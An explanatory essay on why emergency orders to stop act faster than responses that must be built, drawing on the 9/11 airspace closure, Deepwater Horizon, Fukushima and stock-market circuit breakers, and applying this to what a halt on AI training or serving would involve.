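# Why emergency orders to stop take effect faster than responses that must be built, and which kind an AI halt would be

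## Stop orders, building responses and the time each takes

In an emergency, a government or a company can order people to stop doing something, or it can create something it lacks, such as machines, trained staff or a new agency. Orders to stop often take effect within hours or days, while creating something new often takes months or years. Anyone judging whether there is enough warning time for a response needs to know which kind it is, and responses often combine the two.

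The United States used both a stop order and a response that had to be built after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That morning the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every aircraft over the country, more than 4,500 in all, to land. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), which draws on the agency's records, reports that the sky was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m. Setting up equipment to screen checked bags for explosives took far longer. On 19 November 2001 Congress passed a law that created the Transportation Security Administration and gave it until the end of 2002 to screen every checked bag with this equipment. At the deadline, the equipment covered about 90 percent of bags, according to *Aviation Security* (GAO, 2003), testimony by Congress's auditors.

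The landing order was a stop order, an instruction that only requires people to stop or refrain from an activity. The screening programme was a building response, which works only after someone has created or expanded the equipment, staff, software, knowledge or institution it needs.

Neither example is purely one kind of response. Controllers had to work hard to bring the planes down, though they used radios and runways they already had. While TSA waited for machines, it covered the remaining bags with dogs, hand searches and checks that each bag's owner was on the flight. Such mixtures are normal, so it is risky to estimate how long a response will take from its quickest part alone. If an order to stop is useless without inspectors, and nobody has hired them, the order won't work until they are hired.

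### Four parts of response time

Economists developed much of the vocabulary for these delays while debating whether governments can smooth out booms and slumps. Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948) divided the total lag of a policy into three parts: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. The second lag, Friedman argued, depends very much on the kind of action. A central bank can buy or sell securities very promptly. A tax change takes longer, even with every detail settled in advance, because officials must still inform taxpayers and circulate new forms. Government spending on goods and services is probably the slowest to change. Friedman applied this to cuts as well as increases, because ending projects abruptly wastes much of what has gone into them.

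Bordo and Schwartz (1983), in *The Importance of Stable Money*, credit Friedman with the distinction between an "inside lag", the time before the authority responds, and an "outside lag", the time before the response affects the economy. Sources differ on where the inside lag ends. Cagan and Schwartz start the inside lag of monetary policy when the central bank supplies reserves to the banks and end it when the money stock changes, by which point the authority in Bordo and Schwartz's definition has already responded. Econlib's *What do you mean by policy lags* addresses a similar ambiguity by splitting the last of the textbook lags into the time until policy has really changed and the time until the economy reacts.

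For emergencies it is simplest to use four parts and fix the endpoints of each:

- Recognition runs from the first usable sign of danger until the people who could respond see that they need to.
- Decision runs from there to the giving of the order. Recognition and decision together make up the decision delay.
- Execution runs from the order to the point at which people have carried it out.
- Effect runs from there until the danger actually falls.

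The two American responses show how to measure these times. Those for the landing order come from the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*, Dwyre, and AINonline (2007), which reports what the head of the FAA told Congress. The dates for baggage screening come from GAO, and the last entry comes from Berrick's later GAO testimony, *Aviation Security* (2004).

| Part | Order to land, 11 September 2001 | Explosives screening of checked bags |
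|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 9:03 (second crash in New York) to 9:42 (news of the Pentagon reaches the FAA's command center): 39 minutes | 11 September to 19 November 2001: 69 days, including decision |
| Decision | 9:42 to about 9:45: 3 minutes | Included above |
| Execution | 9:45 to 12:16: about two and a half hours | 19 November 2001 to 31 December 2002: 407 days, and then only about 90 percent of bags |
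| Effect | Almost none: nobody could hijack in flight an aircraft already on the ground | Unknown: in February 2004 TSA still had little data on how well its baggage screeners performed |

These figures depend on a judgment about when each clock starts. In May 2000, GAO reported that its agents, carrying fake police badges, had walked past airport checkpoints to the departure gates. If that report counts as the first usable sign that airport security was weak, the decision delay for better security was about eighteen months rather than 69 days. The time of an order can also be hard to pin down. The FAA issued the written advisory suspending operations in US airspace at 11:06, well over an hour after controllers had begun telling pilots to land. Dating the order from that advisory would give an execution time of 70 minutes, less than half the real one.

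The effect lag, the delay between compliance and results, is the easiest part to forget because everyone has already obeyed the order. Friedman suspected that the policies quickest to enact were the slowest to work, though he admitted that much of this was conjecture. Cagan and Schwartz add that a long wait for a policy to work (the outside lag) can cancel the advantage of adopting it quickly (a short inside lag). The landing order had almost no effect lag because the flights themselves were the danger, but the lag matters whenever the stopped activity has already set off another process.

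### Warning time and the planner's question

Warning time is the time between a usable sign of danger and the harm, if nobody does anything. The planner's question is whether an option can take effect before the harm arrives, which comes down to one comparison:

recognition + decision + execution + effect ≤ warning time

The latest useful time to issue an order is the expected time of the harm, minus the time needed to carry out the order and the time it then takes to have an effect.

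United Airlines Flight 93, the fourth hijacked plane, shows how little time there can be to respond. FAA headquarters learned of the hijacking at 9:34. At about 9:36, an air traffic center in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters. At 9:46, the command center reported that the plane was 29 minutes from Washington, so its expected arrival was about 10:15, roughly 41 minutes after headquarters learned of the hijacking. At 9:49, the command center told headquarters that requesting fighters was a decision "somebody's gonna have to make probably in the next ten minutes". The 9/11 Commission staff found that nobody at headquarters ever made the request. The plane crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 as passengers fought the hijackers, and the air defense sector first heard about the hijacking four minutes later.

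Sending up fighters isn't a stop order, and it required no building because the fighters stood ready, but the same arithmetic applies. A prompt decision might not have been enough. Other fighters, scrambled that morning on a mistaken report about a different plane, received their order at 9:23, were airborne at 9:30 and reached Washington at around 10:07. That is 44 minutes, slightly more than the whole warning time for Flight 93. They had flown out over the ocean by mistake, so a direct flight would have been quicker, but they still had no clearance to shoot when they arrived. The seven minutes between order and takeoff accurately measured how fast the order could be executed but were a poor guide to whether the fighters could protect the city.

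Better forecasting gives officials a usable sign earlier. Friedman noted that accurate forecasts could even make the recognition lag negative, since officials would act before the need arose. But he advised against relying on forecasts because of forecasters' track record.

### What there is to stop in AI

An order to halt AI could be aimed at either of two activities: making a model or running one.

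A modern AI model is a large network of simple calculating units, and the strengths of the connections between them are its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that during training, a program feeds the network data and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The finished weights are a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

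A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model. According to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting the performance of such runs, the largest stage often lasts weeks or months and typically occupies tens of thousands of chips. The chips work in step, so one failure can halt the whole run. Failures are common. When Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected interruptions occurred about once every three hours for 54 days. Engineers therefore periodically save copies of the run's state, called checkpoints, and resume from the latest one after an interruption.

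As a result, stopping a run loses little work. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports a computing infrastructure company's measurements from a cluster of 504 chips that was training a model with 102 billion weights. For most of the period, the system saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours, and each save took an estimated 18 seconds. Across 23 runs that ended abnormally, the average loss was just under an hour of training. Operators who stopped a run shortly after a checkpoint lost only three to six minutes. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use much larger clusters, but the same method works there. *Checkmate* (2025), which proposes a way of saving more often, calculates that with checkpoints every half hour on 16,000 chips, a failure loses about 4,000 chip-hours of work on average, or a quarter of an hour for the whole cluster.

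Restarting is about as easy. On Lablup's cluster, loading the saved state and data back onto the chips took 33 minutes on average, and when a run failed, software could retry it automatically, typically after 11 minutes. So a company willing to halt a training run can do it quickly and lose very little, and for the same reasons it can resume the run within hours. The checkpoint stays on disk, and someone could already use the weights it contains.

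Serving a model means running its finished weights to answer users' requests, which also requires chips but no further training. A company that stops serving a model cuts off its customers, but it keeps the weights and its own staff can still use them. Halting training leaves existing models in service and does not necessarily stop AI capabilities from improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from using more computing power when they answer, rather than from making models larger. An order that covered only the large initial training runs would still allow both methods.

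Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall them once they are released. A government can order the company to stop offering the file, but it may be unable to identify the people who already have copies, let alone reach them.

### Four checks

An estimate for any emergency option, in aviation or in AI, can start from the same questions, taken in this order.

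1. Does stopping itself need something built? Ending one computation in one building needs nothing new. Making sure that nobody restarts it somewhere else may need inspectors and measuring equipment that don't yet exist, and in that case part of the "stop" is really a building response.

2. Do the means of stopping exist today? Somebody must have the authority to give the order and a way to reach everyone it covers, and those people must be able to carry it out with what they already have.

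3. When will the order come? On the morning of the attacks the decision delay was 42 minutes, even with the danger live on television. AI may offer much less obvious signs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may choose measures that fail or do harm, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. An option that takes an hour to execute is no use if the argument over the evidence outlasts the warning.

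4. How long must the stop hold? The FAA began letting aircraft back into the sky two days after the attacks, when the law that would order the new baggage screening was still more than two months away.

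## Why stopping usually takes less time than building, and when it does not

The first thing to check is whether stopping requires building something. Usually it doesn't, for several reasons, any one of which can fail while the others hold. The Deepwater Horizon disaster required two kinds of stopping. On 20 April 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing eleven of the rig's crew. The US government wanted to stop the oil and to stop other companies from drilling similar wells. It ordered the halt to drilling 38 days after the blowout, and officials spent nearly all of that time deciding. Stopping the oil took 87 days, and BP had to invent or adapt equipment to do it.

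### What a stop order can skip

Stopping is usually faster than building largely because stopping ends a flow, while building adds to a stock. *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) explains the distinction with a bathtub. The water in the tub is the stock, such as a company's technical know-how, and the water coming through the tap is the flow, such as the company's research spending. Anyone can turn the tap at once, but the level changes only as water runs in or out. The paper uses this to explain why companies struggle to copy their rivals, but the point also applies to emergencies. Drilling is a flow that ends when crews stop working. The ability to close a broken well under 5,000 feet of water is a stock, and in April 2010 there was very little of it. *Oil Spill Response and Containment*, from the presidential National Commission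 on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, concludes that the industry had no proven way to contain a deepwater blowout quickly, apart from trying to close the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on top of the well.

A stop order can therefore work without new inputs. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the drilling halt in a one-page memorandum on 28 May, and the drilling regulator sent it to leaseholders two days later. The order halted work on 33 rigs, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*. Stopping still took some work. According to BOEMRE (2011), the same regulator under a new name, Noble Energy had begun a well in April and did not suspend it until 12 June, leaving plugs in the hole. A half-drilled well can't simply be abandoned, but plugging one is routine work for a drilling crew.

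Everyone under a stop order can also receive the same instruction. Salazar suspended "all pending, current, or approved" drilling of new deepwater wells, and that one order covered all 33 wells. By contrast, each of BP's attempts to stop the oil needed its own procedure. According to *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, BP drafted the procedures with government officials in Houston, who approved them. Officials in Louisiana then reviewed them again before a Coast Guard admiral gave final approval.

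But the moratorium failed in court because of that uniformity. Companies that serviced the rigs began suing on 7 June, and on 22 June a federal judge, Martin Feldman, barred the government from enforcing it. Most of the objections in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2010) concern the moratorium's breadth. It covered water deeper than 500 feet, though Interior's own safety report had seemed to set the threshold at 1,000. Most of the rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion, and there was no sign that Salazar had considered suspending rigs one at a time until each met the new rules. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Feldman asked. Meeting these objections in advance might have required 33 separate judgments and delayed the order. Salazar issued a second suspension on 12 July, this time supported by what the Interior Department's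 press release *Salazar* (2010) calls an extensive record. The first, quicker order had left the government unable to enforce a halt for the twenty days between the ruling and the second suspension.

Officials can order a stop without knowing much about what went wrong. Feldman also objected to this, because the government had halted everyone although "no one yet fully knows why" the rig had failed. Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* quotes the environmental group's attorney David Guest arguing the reverse. If a 747 crashed, Guest said, it would be reasonable to ground the fleet for as long as it took to find the cause. Guest seems right about speed, since not knowing the cause is a reason to suspect the other rigs. But Feldman had a point too, because officials who don't know the cause can't easily say whom the order should cover or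 when it should end.

Lack of information does far more damage to a response that must be built than to an order to stop. In late May BP tried a "top kill", which meant pumping heavy mud into the well to force the oil back down. BP's vice-president of engineering told the inquiry's staff that, at the planned pumping rates, this was unlikely to work if more than 15,000 barrels a day were coming out. The government's official estimate was 5,000, but it later estimated that the flow in early May had been about 60,000. BP pumped on three successive days and failed each time.

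Compliance with a stop order is often easy to check, because a rig is either drilling or it isn't, but it can be hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Three days after the blowout, the Coast Guard admiral in charge said that the blowout preventer appeared to have sealed the well. By the next morning, underwater vehicles had found two leaks. Engineers then tried to close one of the preventer's valves through an external panel, but nobody realised for nearly ten days that the panel operated a different valve. Transocean, the rig's owner, had changed the plumbing without properly recording it.

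This difference in checking is one reason courts are more willing to forbid an act than to order one. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to make a company keep a loss-making supermarket open, although its lease required it to. The judges did not want to supervise the running of a business through repeated hearings, with punishment for contempt as their only means of enforcement. They were less worried about orders to achieve a definite result, such as repairing a building, because a court can inspect the finished work. American courts are similarly reluctant. A federal appeals court held in *Martinez v. Mathews* (1976) that it particularly disfavours pretrial orders to act, and that whoever wants one needs the facts and the law clearly on their side.

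The drilling dispute produced both an order to stop and an order to act. The order to stop was an injunction barring the government from enforcing the moratorium. Feldman (2010) issued it, effective immediately, fifteen days after the first company sued, and Salazar (2010), in *Immediate Prohibition from Enforcing the Moratorium on Drilling New Deepwater Wells*, notified every Interior employee the next day. The order to act took much longer. The House Oversight Committee's *BP Oil Spill Recovery Effort* (2012), a staff report hostile to the moratorium, says that after the halt ended in October, the regulator issued no new deepwater permits until a judge ordered it to act on five.

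### Why building resists a rush

Building is slow mainly because its steps have to happen in order. Suppose a government wants a new piece of safety equipment. Officials take six months to approve it. Engineers then take two months to design it, suppliers four to make the parts, crews two to install it and inspectors one to certify it. The staff who will run it need three months of training, which can begin once the design is settled.

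| Step | Can start after | Length | Months, ordinary times | Months, if approval takes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | – | 6 months | 0 to 6 | one day |
| Design | Approval | 2 months | 6 to 8 | 0 to 2 |
| Parts | Design | 4 months | 8 to 12 | 2 to 6 |
| Installation | Parts | 2 months | 12 to 14 | 6 to 8 |
| Certification | Installation | 1 month | 14 to 15 | 8 to 9 |
| Staff training | Design | 3 months | 8 to 11 | 2 to 5 |

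The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Here it runs from approval through design, parts and installation to certification and takes 15 months. Training isn't on it, because the staff are ready four months before they have anything to run.

Now suppose a crisis cuts approval from six months to a day. The equipment still takes nine months after approval, but a stop order that needs the same approval now takes only a day. The stop order goes from two and a half times as fast as the equipment to about 270 times as fast, only because approval is quicker. Urgency can remove most of the time people spend deciding, but much less of the time suppliers spend making parts. That may be the biggest single reason the gap looks so much wider in emergencies than at other times.

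Halving the training time would not speed up the response, since the equipment would still arrive in month nine. Training would cause a delay only if it took more than seven months. But the critical path would change if the government already had a finished design and parts in stock. Installation and certification would then take three months, the same as training, so finishing a week sooner would mean cutting a week from both.

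Doubling the spending on the steps that do matter often doesn't halve the time they take. Dierickx and Cool call this "time compression diseconomies". A company gains more know-how by spending at a steady rate over a given period than by spending at twice the rate for half as long. They suggest that MBA students would not learn as much in one year as in two, even if everything except time were doubled. For evidence they cite earlier studies of industrial research, where crash programmes typically achieve less than slower ones. They also say that many assets don't behave this way, so a planner can't assume that a particular one does. Extra money probably does most to speed up the supply of goods that a factory already makes.

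BP's experience was similarly mixed. Money was not a constraint. One contractor recalled that if BP couldn't jump the queue at a machine shop, "they bought the machine shop". When BP wanted a steel dome to lower over the leak, early reports said installing it might take four weeks. BP had one ready in about ten days, largely because it already owned several and only had to modify one. Drilling a relief well, which meets the damaged well deep underground so that crews can cement it shut, took much longer. BP's head of exploration operations expected it to take about 100 days. The rig began on 2 May and finished 140 days later, after interruptions that included a tropical storm. A second rig started a back-up well on 17 May, but this did not speed up the first.

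It can also be hard to tell whether resources are scarce or responders haven't looked hard enough for them. The BP executive in charge of collecting the leaking oil said that only the supply of suitable ships had limited how fast BP could add capacity. A senior Coast Guard official disagreed, saying that BP hadn't considered ships that other companies had on charter until the government pushed it to.

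Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The people who already know the work have to stop and teach the newcomers. More people also have to keep in touch with each other. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of five has 10 pairs and a team of ten has 45. Brooks admitted that his claim was an outrageous oversimplification. It holds best for work that is hard to divide and needs a lot of background knowledge.

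The Gulf response badly needed more people. The regulator had at most five in Houston, and one of them, working more than 80 hours a week, still missed over half of BP's daily engineering meetings. But the scientists whom the government sent in May first had to learn deepwater petroleum engineering. Teams from three national laboratories worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's offices while the regulator's staff were on the third, and one regulator who was there from late April to early July never dealt with them. At one point the laboratories were trying to interpret a pressure gauge that had probably jammed. Still, the newcomers persuaded BP to fit accurate pressure sensors to the final cap, and those proved critical in July. The extra people seem to have helped once they had learned the job, which took weeks.

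### The leak that no order could stop

Drilling at BP's well ended on the night of the blowout without any order, because the rig was on fire. Pressure in the reservoir then drove the oil out. Even if every company in the Gulf had obeyed the moratorium from the first hour, this well would have leaked just as much. Stopping the leak was a response that had to be built, and most of the early attempts failed.

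| Attempt | Dates in 2010 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the blowout preventer | 21 April to 5 May | Some valves closed, but oil kept flowing |
| Steel dome over the leak | 6 to 7 May | Ice-like gas hydrates clogged it and it began to float |
| Tube inside the broken pipe | 16 to 25 May | Collected about 22,000 barrels in all |
| Top kill | 26 to 28 May | Failed |
| Loose-fitting cap | From 3 June | Collected nearly 15,000 barrels a day by 8 June |
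| Tight-fitting cap | Installed 10 to 12 July, closed 15 July | Stopped the flow |
| Relief well | 2 May to 19 September | Sealed the well permanently |

Not all of the 87 days went to construction. BP had discussed a tight cap within a week of the blowout. After the top kill failed, BP suspected that pressure-relief disks in the well's casing had collapsed. If they had, closing the top might push oil sideways into the rock and up through the sea floor, where containing it would be nearly impossible. So BP and the government set the idea aside, and serious planning for the cap began only in mid-June. Several government scientists later thought it more likely that the top kill had failed because the flow was too strong. If they were right, the poor estimate of the flow contributed to the failure of the top kill and then to a delay of two weeks or more in pursuing the cap, which worked.

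Even closing the cap required more knowledge than imposing the moratorium. Officials and BP agreed in advance how to interpret the pressure inside. Above 7,500 pounds per square inch, the well could stay shut for the full 48 hours of the test. Below 6,000, BP had to reopen it within six hours, because oil was probably escaping underground. Between those pressures, the test could run for 24 hours. The reading was just over 6,600. That evening the government's science advisers concluded that the well was leaking into the rock and that BP should reopen it. Coast Guard admiral Kevin Cook reminded the decision-makers that they had agreed to allow 24 hours at that pressure. Overnight, government hydrologist Paul Hsieh used a colleague's phone photograph of the pressure curve to build a model that explained the reading without any significant leak, and the cap stayed shut.

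The moratorium had to allow the drilling needed for the repair. Interior's safety report recommended halting work on the 33 permitted wells but exempted BP's relief wells. Industry and government experts told the inquiry that relief wells were the only accepted method with a high chance of success, so a ban on all deepwater drilling would have stopped the most trusted remedy.

The length of the halt also came to depend on what had to be built. The Interior Department's report had described the halt as time to put new safety measures in place. When Salazar lifted the suspension on 12 October, operators still had to show that they could get containment equipment promptly after a blowout. Noble Energy received the first deepwater permit on 28 February 2011, after contracting to use a capping stack, the kind of tight cap that had closed BP's well. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon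 Oil Spill's *Learning from the Macondo Disaster* warned that its full safety programme would take several years but said drilling did not need to wait for all of it.

### The reactors that stopped in time

An earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan at 14:46 on 11 March 2011 (Suzuki 2026, *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation*). Sensors detected the shaking, and the three reactors then running shut down within seconds, without anyone having to recognise a danger or give an order.

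Shutting down a reactor ends the chain reaction that produces most of its heat, but the radioactive material left behind keeps decaying and giving off heat. This heat is about 6 percent of the reactor's full power just after shutdown. A day later it is still around half a percent, which was roughly ten megawatts for Unit 3. If nothing carries this heat away, the water around the fuel boils off and the fuel melts.

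Cooling therefore had to continue, and most of the cooling systems needed electricity. The earthquake cut the outside supply, and emergency diesel generators started within about a minute. The tsunami began to arrive about 41 minutes after the earthquake and flooded generators, batteries and electrical panels, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). According to the American Nuclear Society, the current generation of this broad reactor type uses passive safety systems, which rely on natural forces such as gravity, only for shutdown. Engineers had designed shutdown, but not cooling, to work in almost any circumstances.

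In Unit 1, a safety feature made matters worse. When its control circuit lost power, it signalled the cooling system's valves to close, as it would if a pipe had broken. Without working instruments, the operators took about three hours to be sure that the cooling had failed, and the plant's emergency centre didn't fully understand this until shortly before midnight. By the time fresh water reached the reactor at 05:46 the next morning, the fuel was already damaged. In Unit 2, the operators had started a different cooling system just before the power failed. Its valves stayed open, and it ran for almost three days, although nobody could control it.

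Unit 3 still had batteries, and its operators kept it cool for a day and a half. At 02:45 on 13 March they switched off the emergency pump that was supplying the reactor, because they doubted it would last and planned to use a fire pump instead. They then couldn't open the valves to lower the pressure enough for the fire pump, and they couldn't restart the emergency pump. The National Research Council committee estimated that they had less than two hours before damage to the core began. Workers took almost two hours to collect batteries from cars and another hour to connect them. Water went in at 09:25, six hours and forty minutes after the operators switched off the emergency pump. The committee doubted that the plan would have worked even if the valves had opened, because the fire pump was probably too weak.

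Unit 4 wasn't running that day. Its fuel was in a storage pool during maintenance, but it still gave off heat. Modelling in the National Academies' *Summary* (2016) suggests that by mid-April the water had fallen to less than two metres above the fuel racks. Unit 5 fared better because one air-cooled generator at Unit 6 stood above the flood. Workers connected it to Unit 5 overnight, using a link that was in place before the earthquake.

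### Does the danger end when people stop?

Anyone proposing a halt needs to establish whether the danger would end if people stopped acting or would continue by itself. On 11 September 2001, the danger ended once the aircraft had landed. The drilling moratorium removed the chance of a blowout at a well that nobody was drilling. But oil kept flowing from BP's well and the reactors at Fukushima kept producing heat without anyone doing anything, and downloaded copies of an AI model would likewise still exist after its developer was ordered to stop.

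Stopping can end some sources of harm in an emergency but not others, so it helps to consider each source separately. Shutting down the Fukushima reactors removed well over nine-tenths of their heat, which was worthwhile even though the remaining heat destroyed three of them. If a source continues after everything else has stopped, responders need to estimate how long it would take to do harm, because that is how long they have to build a response. They had under two hours at Unit 3 but weeks at the Unit 4 pool, which was long enough for workers to bring in water.

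Some activities keep a danger under control, and stopping them makes things worse. Running the pump at Unit 3 and drilling the relief wells were two examples. Whoever drafts a stop order needs a list of these activities before issuing it, which takes some knowledge of the danger even when the order is one page long.

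## Check whether the means of stopping already exist: the 2001 airspace closure and stock market trading halts

If a danger would end once people stopped, the next step is to check whether anyone already has the means to make them stop. On 11 September 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration cleared US airspace using radar, radios and controllers that had been in place since long before the attacks. American stock exchanges can now halt trading within seconds, but they had no agreed way of doing so when prices crashed in 1987, and the first rules took a year to write.

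### How controllers landed 4,500 aircraft

The FAA divided the country among 22 control centres, and a national Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, oversaw the flow of traffic. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, every aircraft above 10,000 feet had to send a transponder signal, which put its identity and altitude on a controller's screen. Airline pilots were already in radio contact with that controller. To land every aircraft, the Command Center only had to give the order to the FAA's own facilities, whose controllers passed it to the pilots.

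The work was easy to divide among controllers. The Indianapolis controller who lost track of American 77, the plane that hit the Pentagon, had fourteen other planes in his sector. If that was a typical load, 300 controllers making fifteen radio calls each could have reached all 4,500 aircraft. Pilots didn't have to do anything unusual, since they all knew how to land and were going to do so that day anyway. Monte Belger, then the FAA's acting deputy administrator, told the 9/11 Commission (2004) that about one flight landed every two seconds.

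Controllers sent planes to the nearest airport, so the planes could land on runways all over the country. Flights arriving over the ocean diverted to Canada, according to the trade publication AIN (2007), and Canada soon closed its own airspace. The American halt therefore depended partly on Canadian airports, which no American official could have replaced that morning.

The Command Center could also make exceptions. It released medical, military and police flights after recording who was on board and giving each one its own transponder code. Controllers could then tell a permitted flight from one that had ignored the order.

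Accounts differ on when the last plane landed. Belger's sworn testimony supports the FAA's time of 12:16 p.m., but AINonline cites field reports of civilian flights landing as late as 2:07 p.m. If those reports are right, the order took about four hours and twenty minutes to carry out instead of two and a half hours, but the halt was still complete the same day. Small planes flying by sight may account for some of the uncertainty, because their pilots often don't need to talk to a controller, and at least one of the FAA's counts left these planes out.

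The order to land worked only on people willing to obey it. The hijackers had turned off the transponders on three of the four planes, and Flight 93 kept flying for about eighteen minutes after the order, until it crashed. Landing everyone else still helped, because it kept any other hijackers from using those planes and left air defenders fewer aircraft to sort through. But the FAA had no way to make a hostile pilot land, and we can't infer how long that would have taken from how quickly cooperative pilots landed.

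### Who gave the order, and whether there was a plan

The landing order was the third of five orders, after two narrower ones. The times of the first three orders below come from the 9/11 Commission, the time of the airport closure comes from AINonline, and the last entry comes from the commission's 2004 hearing.

| Time | Order | Who gave it | Minutes after the second crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | No flights into, out of or through New York's airspace | New York's control centre | 2 |
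| 9:25 | No civilian departures anywhere in the country | Command Center | 22 |
| 9:42 to 9:45 | All aircraft to land | Command Center | 39 to 42 |
| 10:39 | All civil airports to close | FAA | 96 |
| About 11:00 | Military restrictions on the airspace | NORAD, the air defence command | About 120 |

The people nearest the problem acted first. New York's controllers closed their own airspace two minutes after the second crash, without waiting for Washington. Twenty minutes later a manager at the Command Center asked FAA headquarters whether it wanted to stop departures nationwide. The Command Center gave the order itself while the executives were still discussing it.

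Ben Sliney was on his first day as the Command Center's national operations manager. He later testified that he believed he had the authority to stop departures and to land everyone. Stopping departures was familiar to him, and regional stops already covered most of the East Coast, so the national one was "a matter of scope". The order to land was new, and Sliney credited it to the supervisors and specialists around him, who were looking for something more to do when they heard that the Pentagon had been hit. The Department of Transportation at first said that its secretary, Norman Mineta, had grounded all traffic at 9:25, but AINonline found that the grounding was well under way in the regions by then.

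A plan for clearing the airspace already existed. The FAA and the military had written it in 1971 in case of a Soviet bomber attack and called it SCATANA, short for Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids. FAA officials reinvented much of it on September 11. AINonline reports that they probably didn't know about the plan that day, and that the agency fetched a copy from its archives afterwards.

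Nobody followed the plan exactly, which may have been for the best. General Ralph Eberhart, who commanded NORAD, testified that it called for switching off the navigation aids to keep enemy bombers from using them, but thousands of airliners needed those aids to land. The plan also gave the military control of the airspace, and NORAD had no way to keep four or five thousand aircraft from colliding. Eberhart insisted on changes before putting it into effect. The navigation aids stayed on, the FAA kept control of the traffic, and police and medical flights could continue.

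So having a plan mattered less that morning than having a working system run by people who used it every day. This is probably true only when the emergency order resembles routine work. Controllers tell pilots where to go all the time, and the FAA had grounded flights for defence exercises at least three times before. If the order had required controllers to do something they had never done, forgetting the plan would have mattered more.

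### What the same attacks left to build

The halt could not make flying safe once it ended. The FAA restarted traffic two days after the halt began, "a little at a time", according to a memo that Dwyre quotes. Airports first had to recertify their security, and most of the lasting protection had to come later.

Some of it came quickly. Belger testified that on the morning after the attacks the FAA began setting up direct lines between its control centres and NORAD, with instructions to call at once about any suspicious plane. It also set up a round-the-clock link among federal agencies. The first version was cruder than what followed, but it took little time because the telephones and staff were already there.

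The parts that needed new people or new hardware took more than a year. The law that created the TSA gave it until 19 November 2002, fourteen months after the attacks, to replace private contractors' staff at airport checkpoints with federal screeners. The TSA had six more weeks to start screening every checked bag by machine, and it missed that deadline. Airlines had until 9 April 2003, almost nineteen months after the attacks, to fit reinforced cockpit doors. Although a door is much simpler than an air traffic system, somebody had to set a standard for it, manufacturers had to design and certify doors for each type of aircraft, and crews had to install them across whole fleets.

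Kraus recounts in *Looking Back on 9/11*, a history written for the FAA, that building the TSA also took all the staff and equipment from the FAA's intelligence office. By 2005 the FAA had recognised that it still needed its own threat analysis, and it set up the function again. Transferring trained people is quicker than training new ones, but planners have to account for the loss to the agency those people leave.

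The 2001 airspace closure relied on systems the country had built earlier. Kraus dates the FAA's headquarters operations centre to 1970 and describes repeated expansions after a rash of hijackings in 1979. Controllers could clear the airspace because telling pilots to land was part of their ordinary work, even though nobody had built the air traffic system in order to shut it down.

### Trading halts as decisions made in advance

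Stock exchanges had to create their emergency stop. A market-wide circuit breaker is a rule that halts all share trading when prices fall by a fixed amount within a day. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. A presidential task force concluded that it was far better to design halts beforehand than to rely on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", meaning the disorder that stops trading when there are too few buyers or the systems can't cope.

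The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved the first rules exactly a year after the crash. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the current version permanent, describes how the rules changed.

| Approved | Reason for the change | Falls that trigger a halt | Length of halt |
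|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Crash of October 1987 | 250 and 400 points, then about 12 and 19 percent | One hour, two hours |
| 1997 | Share prices had risen | 350 and 550 points | 30 minutes, one hour |
| 1998 | First real halts, in October 1997 | 10, 20 and 30 percent | 30 minutes to the rest of the day, depending on the hour |
| 2012 | Flash crash of May 2010 | 7, 13 and 20 percent | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, the rest of the day |

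A trigger can go out of date while nobody is using it. The early triggers were set in points, so they became more sensitive as share prices rose, and by July 1996 a fall of 250 points was only 4.5 percent. Even after the triggers were raised in 1997, the first halt came at a fall of 4.54 percent. The market had fallen that far on eleven earlier days since 1945 without any need for a halt. After trading resumed, prices fell further and the second trigger closed the market for the day.

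Regulators then raised the levels that trigger a halt, and the new levels proved too high in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. Some shares traded for a penny. The fall never reached the 10 percent needed for a halt, and after 2:30 even a 10 percent fall wouldn't have triggered one.

The present rules use the S&P 500, a broader index of large companies. A fall of 7 or 13 percent from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent at any time of day ends trading for the day. The SEC approved this redesign on 31 May 2012, almost 25 months after the flash crash.

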